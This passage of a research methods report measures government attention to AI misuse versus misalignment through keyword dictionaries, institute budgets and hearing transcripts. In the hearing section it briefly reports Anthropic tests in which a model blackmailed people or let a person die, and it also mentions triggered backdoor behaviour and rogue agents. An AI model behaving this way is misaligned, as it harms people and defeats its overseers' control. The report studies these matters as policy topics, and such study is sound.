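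The drawback is the amount of coding required. If coders read a sample of 500 passages from one year and found 20 on misalignment, or 4%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.6% to 6.1%. The researcher couldn't tell whether attention had risen by a quarter since the year before. Measuring such a rare subject precisely takes either a very large sample or a dictionary that helps coders find relevant passages.

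Gary King, Patrick Lam and Margaret Roberts published a method for building such a dictionary in 2017. One of their motivating cases was social media in China, where users keep inventing words to get past censors. They argued that people are bad at thinking up search terms unaided, but much better at recognising good ones in a list. Their method normally starts from documents that contain a known keyword. Starting from passages that coders have labelled by meaning makes the result less dependent on the old vocabulary. The steps are then:

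1. Put the passages that coders labelled as misalignment in a reference set, and the passages that nobody has labelled in a search set.
2. Train several classifiers to tell the two sets apart by the words they contain.
3. Collect the search-set passages that the classifiers mistake for reference passages. These form the target set, which should contain many passages on misalignment that nobody has found yet.
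4. Rank words and phrases by how much more common they are in the target set than in the rest of the search set.
5. Read the top of the list with examples of each term in use, keep the good terms, label the new passages they find, and repeat until the list yields nothing useful.

The ranking favours distinctive terms over common ones. In an invented example, "subvert oversight" appears in 12 of 200 target passages (6%) and 3 of 5,000 other passages (0.06%), so it is 100 times as common in the target set. "Control" appears in 90 of the target passages (45%) and 1,400 of the others (28%), so it is only 1.6 times as common. The ratio is unreliable for very rare terms, since a phrase that occurs once in the target set and nowhere else would rank above everything. The researcher should therefore require a minimum number of uses.

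A person still has to read the list because classifiers also pick up the wording of particular authors. If half of the labelled passages came from the Senate bill, "Secretary of Energy" might rank near the top. The method can also miss new terms because it finds them through surrounding words, such as "developers" or "shutdown", and a passage that shares none of this language with older ones won't reach the target set. Coders therefore need to keep labelling some randomly chosen passages each year.

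### Removing false hits

Each candidate term needs a check of its precision, the share of its hits that concern the subject. In the Action Plan, "control" has a precision of 3 out of 23, or 13%. Of the other 20 uses, 19 concern export restrictions and one, "use control", is unclear.

Ignoring "export control" removes only 12 of the 19. The other seven use phrases such as "U.S. controls" and "plurilateral controls", so precision rises only to 3 out of 11. Searching for "AI control" instead removes every false hit in the plan but misses two of the three relevant ones, which appear in the phrase "AI interpretability, control, and robustness".

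"Alignment" causes similar trouble. The Senate bill uses it once, for alignment between risks and regulatory responses, and the Action Plan uses it for workforce investments and for agreement among allies on export controls. Strategies also often contain phrases such as "alignment with the national strategy". Excluding "alignment with" would remove many of these uses, but it would also remove "alignment with human intent", the only use of the word in the Bletchley Declaration. Counting "alignment" in any sentence about AI models would include irrelevant uses. For example, the Action Plan proposes testing Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", which is about a model's behaviour but not about whether it does what its developers want.

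For a term with this many meanings, it is usually better to use the dictionary to find candidates and have people or a language model decide which ones count. Rules are good enough for fixed phrases such as "export control officer", but they should delete only the phrase, not the passage around it, because a paragraph on chip exports could also mention a rogue system.

A term's precision, like a language model's error rates, needs to be checked separately in each period. A sample of 50 hits per term in each period is a reasonable start. If "control" has a precision of 60% in one year and 15% in the next, its raw count could double while the number of relevant uses fell by half.

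### Linking an old dictionary to a new one

A researcher who starts using a better dictionary partway through a series will create a jump on that date. Statisticians face the same problem when they change the goods in a price index. They usually collect both versions for a while and use the overlap to link them:

linked count = old count × (new count in the overlap / old count in the overlap)

In this invented series, the researcher runs both dictionaries on the documents from 2023. The old dictionary matches 30 passages and the new one matches 45, so the link factor is 1.5.

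| Passages found (invented numbers) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old dictionary | 40 | 36 | 30 | | |
| New dictionary | | | 45 | 48 | 54 |
| Linked series | 60 | 54 | 45 | 48 | 54 |

Without the link, attention would seem to rise by 25% between 2022 and 2023, from 36 to 45. The linked series falls by 17%, as do the counts from the old dictionary.

Linking assumes that the old dictionary missed the same share of relevant passages in 2021 as in 2023, which is doubtful when vocabulary is drifting. The old terms were probably more widely used in 2021, so the dictionary would have missed less then, and multiplying by 1.5 would make early attention look too high. If hand-coding put the true 2021 figure at 44 instead of 60, attention would have risen by 23% by 2025 instead of falling by 10%, as the linked series shows. Several years of overlap can reveal the problem,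 because a link factor that goes from 1.1 to 1.3 to 1.5 means that no single factor is right for every year.

The factor is also imprecise when counts are small. If the 45 passages the new dictionary found in the overlap include all 30 that the old one found, treating the 45 as a sample gives a 95% range for the factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.9. A researcher should carry that range through to every earlier year.

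Researchers can't go back and survey shop prices from 2021, but documents from that year usually still exist, so they can run the new dictionary on every year and avoid linking. The new dictionary needs to be checked separately on early documents, where a term like "control" may have had a different meaning. Linking is most useful when only somebody else's published counts survive, or when the old series was hand-coded and would be too expensive to repeat.

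### Misuse terms change too

The Action Plan's policy chapters and the Senate bill both discuss AI misuse without using the word "misuse". The plan warns that AI could help "malicious actors" make dangerous pathogens, and the bill refers to "weaponization" by foreign adversaries and terrorist groups. A dictionary containing only "misuse" would produce two matches in the Bletchley Declaration and none in these two texts, which could be mistaken for a loss of interest. Adding "malicious use" wouldn't help, since neither text contains that phrase.

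Searching for "malicious" finds more, but the results need checking. The plan uses the word eight times, and four of those uses clearly concern misuse, one about deepfakes and three about biological threats. The others refer to threats against AI companies, attacks on AI systems such as data poisoning, and hidden flaws in foreign models. The hostile people in these cases mostly attack AI systems rather than use them to cause harm.

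"National security risk" is even harder to interpret. The plan uses the phrase three times in a passage that names cyberattacks and weapons, so there it mostly means misuse. Elsewhere it calls the electricity grid a "cornerstone of national security". The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with the vaguer statement that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations". These could include a terrorist with a capable model, a model that escapes its developer, or a foreign rival with better models. When a passage contains only the general phrase, coders should use "cause unstated".

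Researchers should put the same amount of work into both dictionaries, or the comparison between them will be biased. Suppose a corpus contains 60 passages on misuse and 45 on misalignment. A researcher who updates the misalignment dictionary until it finds all 45, but keeps an old misuse dictionary that finds only half of the 60, will wrongly report that misalignment gets more attention, by 45 passages to 30. The researcher should settle both dictionaries and the rules for handling false hits before calculating any ratio or trend, to avoid choosing terms that favour a preferred answer. They should also publish the result for each earlier version of the dictionaries.

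## Measuring the budgets and research of government AI institutes

Measures of spending are less sensitive to wording than measures of text. If an agency renames its work on misalignment, a keyword dictionary may miss it, but the contracts still cost the same. However, public bodies seldom divide their spending by risk. A 2025 European Union tender is one of the few exceptions.

### The EU's safety tender

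The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 it sought contractors to help assess the risks of those models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender at €9,080,000, divided into six lots that organisations could bid for separately. Five lots each cover one kind of systemic risk, and the sixth pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents. The value of each lot comes from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a forum post by someone who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

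| Lot | Value | Share of the tender | Share of the five risk lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | €1.80m | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Cyber offence | €2.00m | 22.0% | 25.0% |
| Loss of control | €1.80m | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20m | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08m | 11.9% | |

These values add up exactly to the newsletter's total. The short description of the tender in the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* lists the same six lots without values, so SamuelK's post is the only source here for the split. Anyone who quotes the split should check it against the full notice (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032).

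The total may also have changed. A July 2025 listing on a Romanian procurement site, licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), gives an estimated value of €9.33m, which is €250,000 more. If all the extra money went to one lot and the others stayed the same, loss of control would have between 19.3% and 22.0% of the tender, and CBRN and cyber offence together would have between 40.7% and 43.4%. The discrepancy would therefore change the shares only slightly, unless the Commission also moved money between lots.

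On SamuelK's figures, the loss-of-control lot gets about 20% of the tender, and the CBRN and cyber offence lots together get about 42%. He describes the latter two as covering models that help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, which is misuse. The loss-of-control lot covers systems that become "too autonomous, deceptive, or hard to control or align with human values", which is mostly misalignment. The gap claim holds for this tender, since misuse gets about 2.1 times the share that misalignment gets.

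That ratio depends on how the manipulation lot, which is dual-cause under the four-code scheme, is counted. Misuse has 55% of the tender and leads misalignment by 2.8 to 1 if the lot counts as misuse, but the lead shrinks to 1.3 to 1 if it counts as misalignment.

Much of the gap comes from the number of lots. The Commission expected to pay as much for work on loss of control as for work on CBRN weapons, but misuse also has a separate lot for cyberattacks. Prices reflect costs as well as priorities. The contractors' tasks include "uplift studies", which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. These can be expensive because they need human participants, so a lot that includes more of them will have a higher price even if officials are no more worried about its subject.

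### From estimates to spending

The lot values are estimates made before bidding. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) announced that FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organisation, would lead the three-year CBRN project with partners including SaferAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, and its project runs to the end of 2028. Neither announcement gives a price.

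A contractor's usual field is a poor guide to what its contract funds. FAR.AI describes its mission as making advanced AI systems trustworthy, secure and aligned with human values, but its project for the Commission, the CBRN lot, is about preventing misuse. A researcher who sorted contracts by the recipient's usual field might therefore count that lot as spending on misalignment. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

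Two contracts for the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had final prices far from their estimates. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), one research contract was first estimated at £2.5m and ended up at £5m. DSIT (2025) advertised another contract, for a fund to buy tests of AI models from outside organisations, at up to £5.3m but awarded only £2.3m. If the EU's loss-of-control contract alone had doubled in price, its share of the tender would have risen from 20% to 33%.

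Researchers should record what stage each sum has reached. A minister *announces* money, the government *allocates* it to a department in its budget, the department *awards* it to an organisation, and that organisation eventually *spends* it. Announcements are good evidence of what a government wants people to notice, but accounts are better evidence of what it did. Comparing sums at different stages can create a false gap between misuse and misalignment funding, for example if a large sum announced for work on cyberattacks is compared with a small invoice for alignment research.

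The tender is also only part of the AI Office's spending. Its €9.08m over three years comes to about €3m a year. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each member of that unit costs more than about €76,000 a year, the unit costs more than the tender.

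The 40 out of 140 staff (29%) work on AI safety of every kind, so their share can't be compared with loss of control's 20% of the tender. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", but this doesn't show that they focus on misuse, because someone who knows how to break into servers can also test whether an AI system would do so unprompted. A usable staff count would split each person's working time between risks and add up the time spent on each as full-time posts.

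### Money at the UK institute

The UK institute has far more money than the EU tender, but its overall budget is not broken down by risk. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's 2025 settlement gave the institute £240m. The settlement set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the institute gets roughly £60m to £80m a year, which is consistent with the £66m a year it reports.

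In October 2026 the government announced another £120m. This would add £40m a year if spread over three years, but would almost triple the institute's budget if spent in a single year. A chart of annual funding should therefore show announced sums separately until it is clear when the money will arrive.

Smaller sums are easier to match to a subject.

| Sum | Stage | Whose money | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
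| Alignment Project, over £27m | Awarded | UK government, other governments, companies and charities | Misalignment |
| Challenge Fund, £5m | Announced | UK government | Several, including misuse |
| Cyber and autonomous capabilities, £5m | Awarded | UK government | Misuse and misalignment |
| Fund for outside tests, £2.3m | Awarded | UK government | Dangerous capabilities and misuse |
| International AI Safety Report, £720,000 | Awarded | UK government | All AI risks |

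These rows can't be added to the £66m, since the institute probably pays for most of its contracts and grants out of that budget.

The largest of the UK's research grants and contracts in the table is also the only one devoted entirely to misalignment. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund to make powerful AI systems "reliably act as we intend them to". The fund's first round gave over £27m to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. That total is much more than the UK's other grants and contracts combined.

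But not all of the £27m is public money. Three of the project's 16 named funders are UK public bodies (the institute itself, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency). The others include Canadian and Australian government institutes, four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic) and several philanthropic funds. The project's website does not break down the total by funder. If the UK government paid half, its contribution would equal about a fifth of the institute's £66m annual budget, though the grants may run for longer than a year.

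A measure of policy attention should count only the government's own contribution. Partners' money is worth reporting separately, because a government that persuades companies to pay for alignment research has acted on misalignment. The programme also takes up staff time, since the institute's alignment team helps to shape the projects and advises researchers. A trend line needs a note that the institute considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, because a fall to zero could otherwise look like a loss of interest.

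The Challenge Fund is harder to classify. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists protecting critical systems from failure and preventing misuse as examples of the fund's research topics. Grants go up to £200,000, so the fund would pay for at least 25 projects if the institute awarded all the money. Coding each project separately would be more reliable than giving the whole fund one code based on its launch announcement.

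### Security money outside the institute

Looking only at the institute would miss most of the new money for AI security in the October 2026 Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association techUK, counts more than £415m, including £165m for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, £120m for the institute, £60m for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70m for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40m, missing from techUK's list, for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents".

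If all the money for biosecurity and cyber defence counts as spending on misuse, the total for misuse is £295m, compared with £40m for rogue agents, a ratio of more than seven to one. This comparison excludes the institute's £120m because the institute works on both.

That count probably overstates spending on misuse. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the new biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The laboratory might detect natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and it uses AI as a tool instead of studying the risks of AI. Cyber defences also protect a hospital from both criminals' malware and misaligned agents. A narrower count would include only money for studying AI systems or responding to incidents that they cause. The rogue agent unit would then be the largest item outside the institute, and misuse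 would have no comparable item. The unit's remit would still need checking, since it may also deal with agents that criminals have sent.

The same newspaper links the package to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during tests. Governments had also been closing websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Some of the money for cyber defence may therefore be a response to AI systems that exceeded their instructions, even though its label mentions only cyberattacks.

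Partners' contributions also need their own column. According to techUK, the Budget's biosecurity initiative will receive up to £200m in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Including this would raise the initiative's total from £165m to as much as £365m, at no extra cost to the taxpayer. The value of the credits also depends on the prices the companies set for their own products. Researchers should also avoid counting the laboratory's £100m twice, because it is part of the £165m that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists for the initiative.

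### Dividing shared costs

Some spending serves several risks. The £5m contract awarded to the research organisation Rethink Priorities has both cyber and autonomous capabilities in its title and is not split into lots. The AI Security Institute (2025) also agreed to pay £720,000 for staff to write and produce the International AI Safety Report, which covers misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. At most institutes, test software and computing are larger shared costs. Leaving shared costs out may exclude a large part of the budget, but including them requires a rule for dividing them among the risks.

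The total cost of work on a risk is:

*T*ᵣ = *D*ᵣ + Σ *S*ⱼ × *u*ⱼᵣ

Here *D*ᵣ is the direct spending on risk *r*, such as the salaries of a team that works only on that risk. *S*ⱼ is shared cost *j*, and *u*ⱼᵣ is the fraction of that cost assigned to risk *r*. For each shared cost, the fractions for all risks must add up to 1.

One rule divides shared costs in proportion to direct spending. Another divides them by recorded use, such as hours of computing. In an invented example, an institute has £20m of direct costs and £10m of shared costs (£8m for computing and £2m for test software). Misalignment experiments use 55% of the computing and 40% of the software, while misuse experiments use 35% and 50%.

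| Cost (invented numbers) | Misuse | Misalignment | Other risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | £10.0m | £5.0m | £5.0m | £20m |
| Total if shared costs follow direct spending | £15.0m | £7.5m | £7.5m | £30m |
| Total if shared costs follow recorded use | £13.8m | £10.2m | £6.0m | £30m |

Misuse gets twice as much funding as misalignment when shared costs are allocated in proportion to direct spending, but only 1.35 times as much when they are allocated by recorded use.

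Dividing shared costs in proportion to direct spending is simple, but it gives the same ratio as leaving them out. Dividing them by recorded use draws on more information, but it requires logs that institutes rarely publish. It can also overstate the attention given to subjects whose experiments use more resources. If a team found a way to run the same experiments with fewer resources, its subject would appear to get less attention.

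The EU's agentic lot can be treated in the same way. Excluding that lot's funding, loss of control receives €1.8m of the tender's €9.08m, or 20%. If the lot's interface were used equally for loss of control and cyber offence, and for nothing else, the loss-of-control share would rise to 26%. Assigning the whole lot to loss of control would raise it to 32%, still below the 42% for CBRN and cyber offence. Misuse therefore receives more of this tender than misalignment however the lot is divided, provided manipulation doesn't count as misalignment.

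Neither rule measures the avoidable cost of a subject, which is what an institute would save by dropping it. If an institute would need the same test software for misuse alone, ending its work on misalignment would save none of the software's cost. For the crowding-out claim, avoidable cost matters more than a fair division of shared costs, because only avoidable spending could have gone to something else. Researchers could ask budget officers which shared costs would shrink if one team closed, and by how much.

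### Whether the UK's change of name moved the work

In his letter about the change from "Safety" to "Security", discussed earlier, Peter Kyle puts misuse first. But in his statement to Parliament on the same day, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he denies that priorities had changed and says that the new name better reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on". He could be right about the research and still want voters to see an institute that deals with crime and weapons.

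Both texts are clearer about what the institute would leave out. Kyle said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing elsewhere. The institute's original remit included bias, so the change may have displaced work on bias rather than on misalignment. The statement also repeats the warning that risks might come from the models themselves and adds that the institute "will be critical" to dealing with those risks.

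Procurement documents provide some independent evidence, because nobody writes them for the press. The 2024 description of the fund for outside tests uses the institute's old name, and the July 2025 description of the cyber and autonomy contract uses the new one. Both give the mission as minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Officials often copy mission statements from one contract to the next, so the match is only weak evidence that the work stayed the same. The 2024 contract also mentions research into whether models comply with harmful requests and how people get around their refusals, so the institute was already paying for work on misuse before its name changed.

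The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the change, covers 11 areas. Each area except dual-use science has a list of future research objectives. This table codes each area by its main subject and counts the top-level items in those lists.

| Code | Research areas | Future objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, safeguards | 21, none of them for dual-use science |
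| Misalignment | Autonomous systems, control, alignment | 19 |
| Dual-cause | Human influence | 6 |
| Neither | Societal resilience | 5 |
| Shared methods | Science of evaluations, getting the best performance from models under test | 8 |

The counts for misuse and misalignment are close, and small coding decisions change which is higher. Some objectives for autonomous systems have items nested under them, and counting each nested item separately would give misalignment 29 objectives and misuse 21. But the agenda's one-line definition of autonomous systems includes "misuse of AI systems escalating out of control". A coder who relied on that line would call the area dual-cause, which would leave misalignment with 11. The institute's shorter list of seven example areas has more areas on misalignment than on misuse, while this longer list has four on misuse and three on misalignment.

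Two of the agenda's areas were new in 2025: criminal misuse, for which Kyle announced a team, and societal resilience. The Alignment Project also began that year. This suggests that the institute added work on both misuse and misalignment, but the agenda was written after the change, so testing the change's effect requires comparing it with an agenda from before February 2025, coded under the same rules. Coders should work from copies with the institute's name and the dates removed, because the word "Security" might lead them to code an ambiguous passage as misuse.

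Published outputs would be better evidence of what researchers did, but they appear late. AgentHarm, the institute's test of whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, appeared at a machine learning conference in April 2025, two months after the change. Submissions were due in autumn 2024, so the work predates the new name. Analysts should date each output by when the project began, or at least leave out the first year after the change.

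The number of outputs may also be too small. Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 of 30 papers before the change concerned misalignment (40%), and 9 of 30 afterwards (30%). The difference is a fall of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 14:

(0.30 − 0.40) ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 30 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 30)

The researcher would need about 350 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Chance matters even when the list of papers is complete rather than a sample, because the researcher wants to know whether priorities changed, and a few papers can fall on either side of the date by luck.

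**Job postings** reflect new priorities sooner than papers do, since a new priority usually needs new staff. Coders should classify the duties in each posting instead of the team's name, and count positions instead of advertisements, because one advertisement may seek five people. Postings measure growth and turnover more than size. For example, a hypothetical misalignment team of 20 that nobody leaves would post no vacancies all year, while a new misuse team of four would post four. Postings are therefore most useful alongside a count of existing staff.

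### The US centre

In June 2025, the US government also took "safety" out of its institute's name, changing it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the next month, gave the centre a mandate that leans towards misuse. The centre was to lead the testing of advanced models for national security risks, including those from cyberattacks and weapons.

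At least one of the centre's contracts fits that mandate. SecureBio (2026) mentions that the centre hired it to develop evaluations of biological threats before it won its part of the EU tender. One contract can't show how the centre divides its money, particularly without a stated price.

Measuring that division would take three kinds of official records. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so its funding may appear only in the explanatory documents that accompany Congress's spending bills, not as a separate line in the law. The federal database of contracts can show whom it pays and what for. Its published evaluations can be coded like the UK institute's papers, and a model tested for several risks would count once under each. A report on a foreign model may contain one chapter on hacking and another on whether the model's agents follow an attacker's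 instructions, so a single code would leave one of them out.

### Work that stays unpublished

Counting publications probably underestimates work on misuse. The UK institute's agenda omits the institute's work on dual-use science, including chemical and biological risks, and says the institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because its work is sensitive. A test that reveals how to get useful advice on weapons from a model is dangerous to publish, whereas a mathematical result on alignment usually isn't. Grants widen this gap in publications, because the Alignment Project pays researchers outside government, and academics generally want to publish.

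If *p*ᵤ is the share of misuse work that an institute publishes and *p*ₐ is the share of misalignment work, then:

published ratio = true ratio × (*p*ᵤ / *p*ₐ)

In an invented example, an institute completes 40 projects on misuse and 20 on misalignment. It publishes a quarter of the misuse projects and three-quarters of the misalignment projects. A researcher counting its papers would find 10 on misuse and 15 on misalignment, and conclude that the institute did 1.5 times as many projects on misalignment as on misuse, when it did twice as many on misuse.

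A researcher who doesn't know the publication rates can still calculate which rates would reverse the result. With 10 papers on misuse and 15 on misalignment, there is actually more research on misuse if its publication rate is less than two-thirds of the rate for misalignment. Officials may be willing to say whether that is likely even if they won't give exact figures.

Secrecy affects work on misalignment as well as misuse. The EU's contractors will build evaluation tools that are private to the Commission for all five risk lots, including loss of control. Some of the UK institute's work on control may also be too sensitive to publish, since a misaligned system or a hostile developer might learn from it. Publication rates can also change over time. If the UK institute became more cautious about publishing after its change of name, its published work on misuse could fall while its actual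 work grew, and a comparison of publication counts before and after the change would wrongly show a decline.

This problem affects budgets and staff numbers less, because an institute can disclose that 30 people work on chemical and biological risks without revealing what they have found. A researcher could ask for each team's annual spending and number of full-time posts, or a member of Parliament could ask a minister. The EU's staff figures came from a question of that kind.

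## Measuring attention in hearings and parliamentary debate

Questions from legislators, like the one that produced the EU's staff figures, are themselves a form of policy attention. Unlike laws and budgets, transcripts show what each legislator chose to raise, including worries that never reached a bill. A member with only five minutes for questions has to leave some topics out. However, a member who spends those five minutes on rogue AI doesn't commit the government to doing anything about it.

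### Choosing what to count in a hearing

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the official transcript of a 100-minute hearing held on 25 June 2025. The hearing was about competition with China, so members who talked about misalignment did so with little prompting from its title. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who used to work at the Pentagon; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

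It is better to code both the transcript and the written testimony, and to report them separately, because the two can differ. Witnesses prepare written statements in advance, so these show what a witness wanted on the record, while the transcript shows what the committee spent its time on. Representative Jill Tokuda said Beall's testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was one of the largest "existential threats", but Beall never used the word "existential" at the hearing. Tokuda then asked whether countries might lose control of their AI systems, ran out of time, and requested written answers. A count based only on the spoken record would include her question but none of the replies.

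The next choice is the unit to count. One option is the speaker turn, which is everything one person says before somebody else speaks. Turns keep sentences in context, but they vary greatly in length. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's opening statement, which fills about 80 lines, less than a third of them about rogue or unsafe AI, counts as one turn, and so does Clark's one-word answer "Correct."

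Counting sentences would reflect length better, but some sentences are hard to classify on their own. The one-word sentence "Correct", for example, confirms that a model in an Anthropic test chose to let a person die, but nobody could tell that from the word alone. In another sentence, Krishnamoorthi warns that China wants to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us", where "which" could refer to China or to the AI. Someone coding sentences would have to guess, but a count of turns isn't affected because other parts of his statement clearly cover both misuse and misalignment. Coding turns and recording the word count of each relevant passage avoids most of these problems.

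Transcripts need some cleaning too. Posters and video clips split Krishnamoorthi's opening statement into seven labelled pieces. One answer that is almost certainly Beall's appears under the name of the member who asked the question. The transcript also quotes Clark as warning that a compromised model might start "writing in secure code", when he must have meant insecure code. Merging the split pieces reduces 160 speaker labels to 148 turns. Excluding the 17 in which the chairman only ran the meeting leaves 131 turns, 71 by members and 60 by witnesses.

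### Coding the June 2025 hearing

In the count below, a turn counts for a subject if any part of it is about that subject, so one turn can count for both misuse and misalignment. A turn counts as misuse only if the speaker names a harmful use of AI, such as propaganda or a cyberattack, or describes someone weaponising it. Talk of winning the race with China or stopping chip smuggling isn't enough. Turns in which the speaker mentions loss of control but doesn't describe a system that acts against people's intentions have their own row, following the earlier decision on that term.

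| Turns that mention each subject | Members (71 turns) | Witnesses (60 turns) | Total (131 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Misalignment | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Loss of control, cause unstated | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Misuse came up in 11 turns, and misalignment or loss of control also came up in 11. Three opening statements were in both groups, so 19 turns mentioned at least one of these subjects. Most of the other turns were about chips, energy, jobs and competition with China.

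Of the 14 members who spoke, six raised misuse and four, two from each party, raised misalignment or loss of control. The misuse topics included the surveillance of Uyghurs, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. On misalignment and loss of control, Krishnamoorthi played a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army" and later asked about the test in which a model let a person die. Representative Neal Dunn asked about Anthropic's blackmail test. Tokuda raised the possibility of an independent AI "actor" that every country would have to deal with, and Representative Nathaniel Moran worried about AI systems that do their own research in ways people can't always control.

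Another 18 turns were doubtful, including one of Beall's that already counts as misuse.

| Doubtful turns | Number | Could count as |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn and Clark on models that behave well until something triggers them | 2 | Both |
| Clark on "an accident or a misuse" | 1 | Both |
| Clark on voluntary tests for CBRN and cyberattack risks | 1 | Both |
| Beall on superintelligence, in a turn that already counts as misuse because of "killer robots" | 1 | Misalignment |
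| Clark's "Correct", and Moran agreeing with a "red line" that Beall had just described | 2 | Misalignment |
| Krishnamoorthi and Clark on a Chinese model that wrote a post promoting anorexia | 2 | Misuse |
| Krishnamoorthi and Clark on American chips that help China do harm | 3 | Misuse |
| Mahnken on Chinese propaganda, social control and military planning | 4 | Misuse |
| A passing reference to deepfakes, and a question about espionage | 2 | Misuse |

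The turns about triggers are especially hard to code. Dunn seemed to imagine a model that changes its behaviour by itself, which would be misalignment. Clark answered by describing a trigger that somebody had planted, which is closer to sabotage.

These cases matter more than the tie in the main table. If every doubtful turn that could be misuse counts as misuse, and only clear cases count as misalignment, misuse leads 26 turns to 8. If doubtful turns are instead resolved in favor of misalignment, and loss of control counts as misalignment, misalignment leads 18 to 11. The hearing therefore can't settle the gap claim. The counts also come from a single reading. A second coder would probably disagree with some of them, most likely on the role of China, because in a hearing about a rival state almost any statement about that state's technology can sound like a warning about misuse.

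A keyword dictionary would also have worked poorly here. Beall thanked Representative Ashley Hinson for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", so a search for "misuse" would return his turn, in which he rejects the word, but not hers.

In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi did not count turns but had a similar impression of the balance. He thought most of the hearing was rhetoric about democracy and winning, with some very good questions about advanced AI. He also quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Both could be right, since misalignment and loss of control came up in only 8% of the turns, but that could still be a lot for Congress.

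### Recording who was invited

Clark was the only witness who spoke about misalignment, in four turns, and Beall was the only one who spoke about loss of control, in two. Mahnken spoke 14 times without raising either subject. If the committee had invited three witnesses with Mahnken's interests, they might not have mentioned misalignment.

Separating members from witnesses only partly solves this problem, because witnesses also influence what members ask. Three of the five members' turns on misalignment or loss of control referred to Anthropic's experiments or Beall's testimony. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn would probably not have asked about those experiments if Clark hadn't been there. Without their two questions and Clark's own turns, the total for misalignment and loss of control would fall from 11 to 5, but the total for misuse only from 11 to 9. One invitation could therefore have turned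 a lead of almost two to one for misuse into a tie.

The invitation is a form of attention, since somebody on the committee decided that Clark was worth hearing. But it is one decision, and it shouldn't count again each time the witness returns to the same subject. Researchers should record who invited each witness, where witnesses work, how often they have appeared before, and what they had published on AI risk before the hearing. The earlier publications are needed because classifying witnesses by their testimony would be circular. Researchers can then recalculate the totals, leaving out one witness at a time.

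Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, made part of such a record for an earlier series, the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recorded testimony. Their subjects included general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach listed each witness's affiliation and type of organisation, then grouped statements of one to six lines into themes to identify which shared understandings of AI the participants relied on.

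Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted three ideas: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. According to Leach, senators adopted these ideas, often dropping the witnesses' caveats. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer but couldn't yet. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

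Leach concludes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but the industry's share depends on how one counts. The findings refer to ten of sixteen participants, while the methods and the appendix give 21 witnesses. In the appendix, eight of the 21 (38%) have "tech industry" as their only label. Including people who also have another label, such as academia, raises the number to 11, and adding former employees raises it to 13 (62%).

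Affiliation is also a weak guide to which risk a witness will discuss. Yoshua Bengio, who is listed under both academia and the technology industry, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Nvidia's chief scientist, who is also listed under the technology industry, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle".

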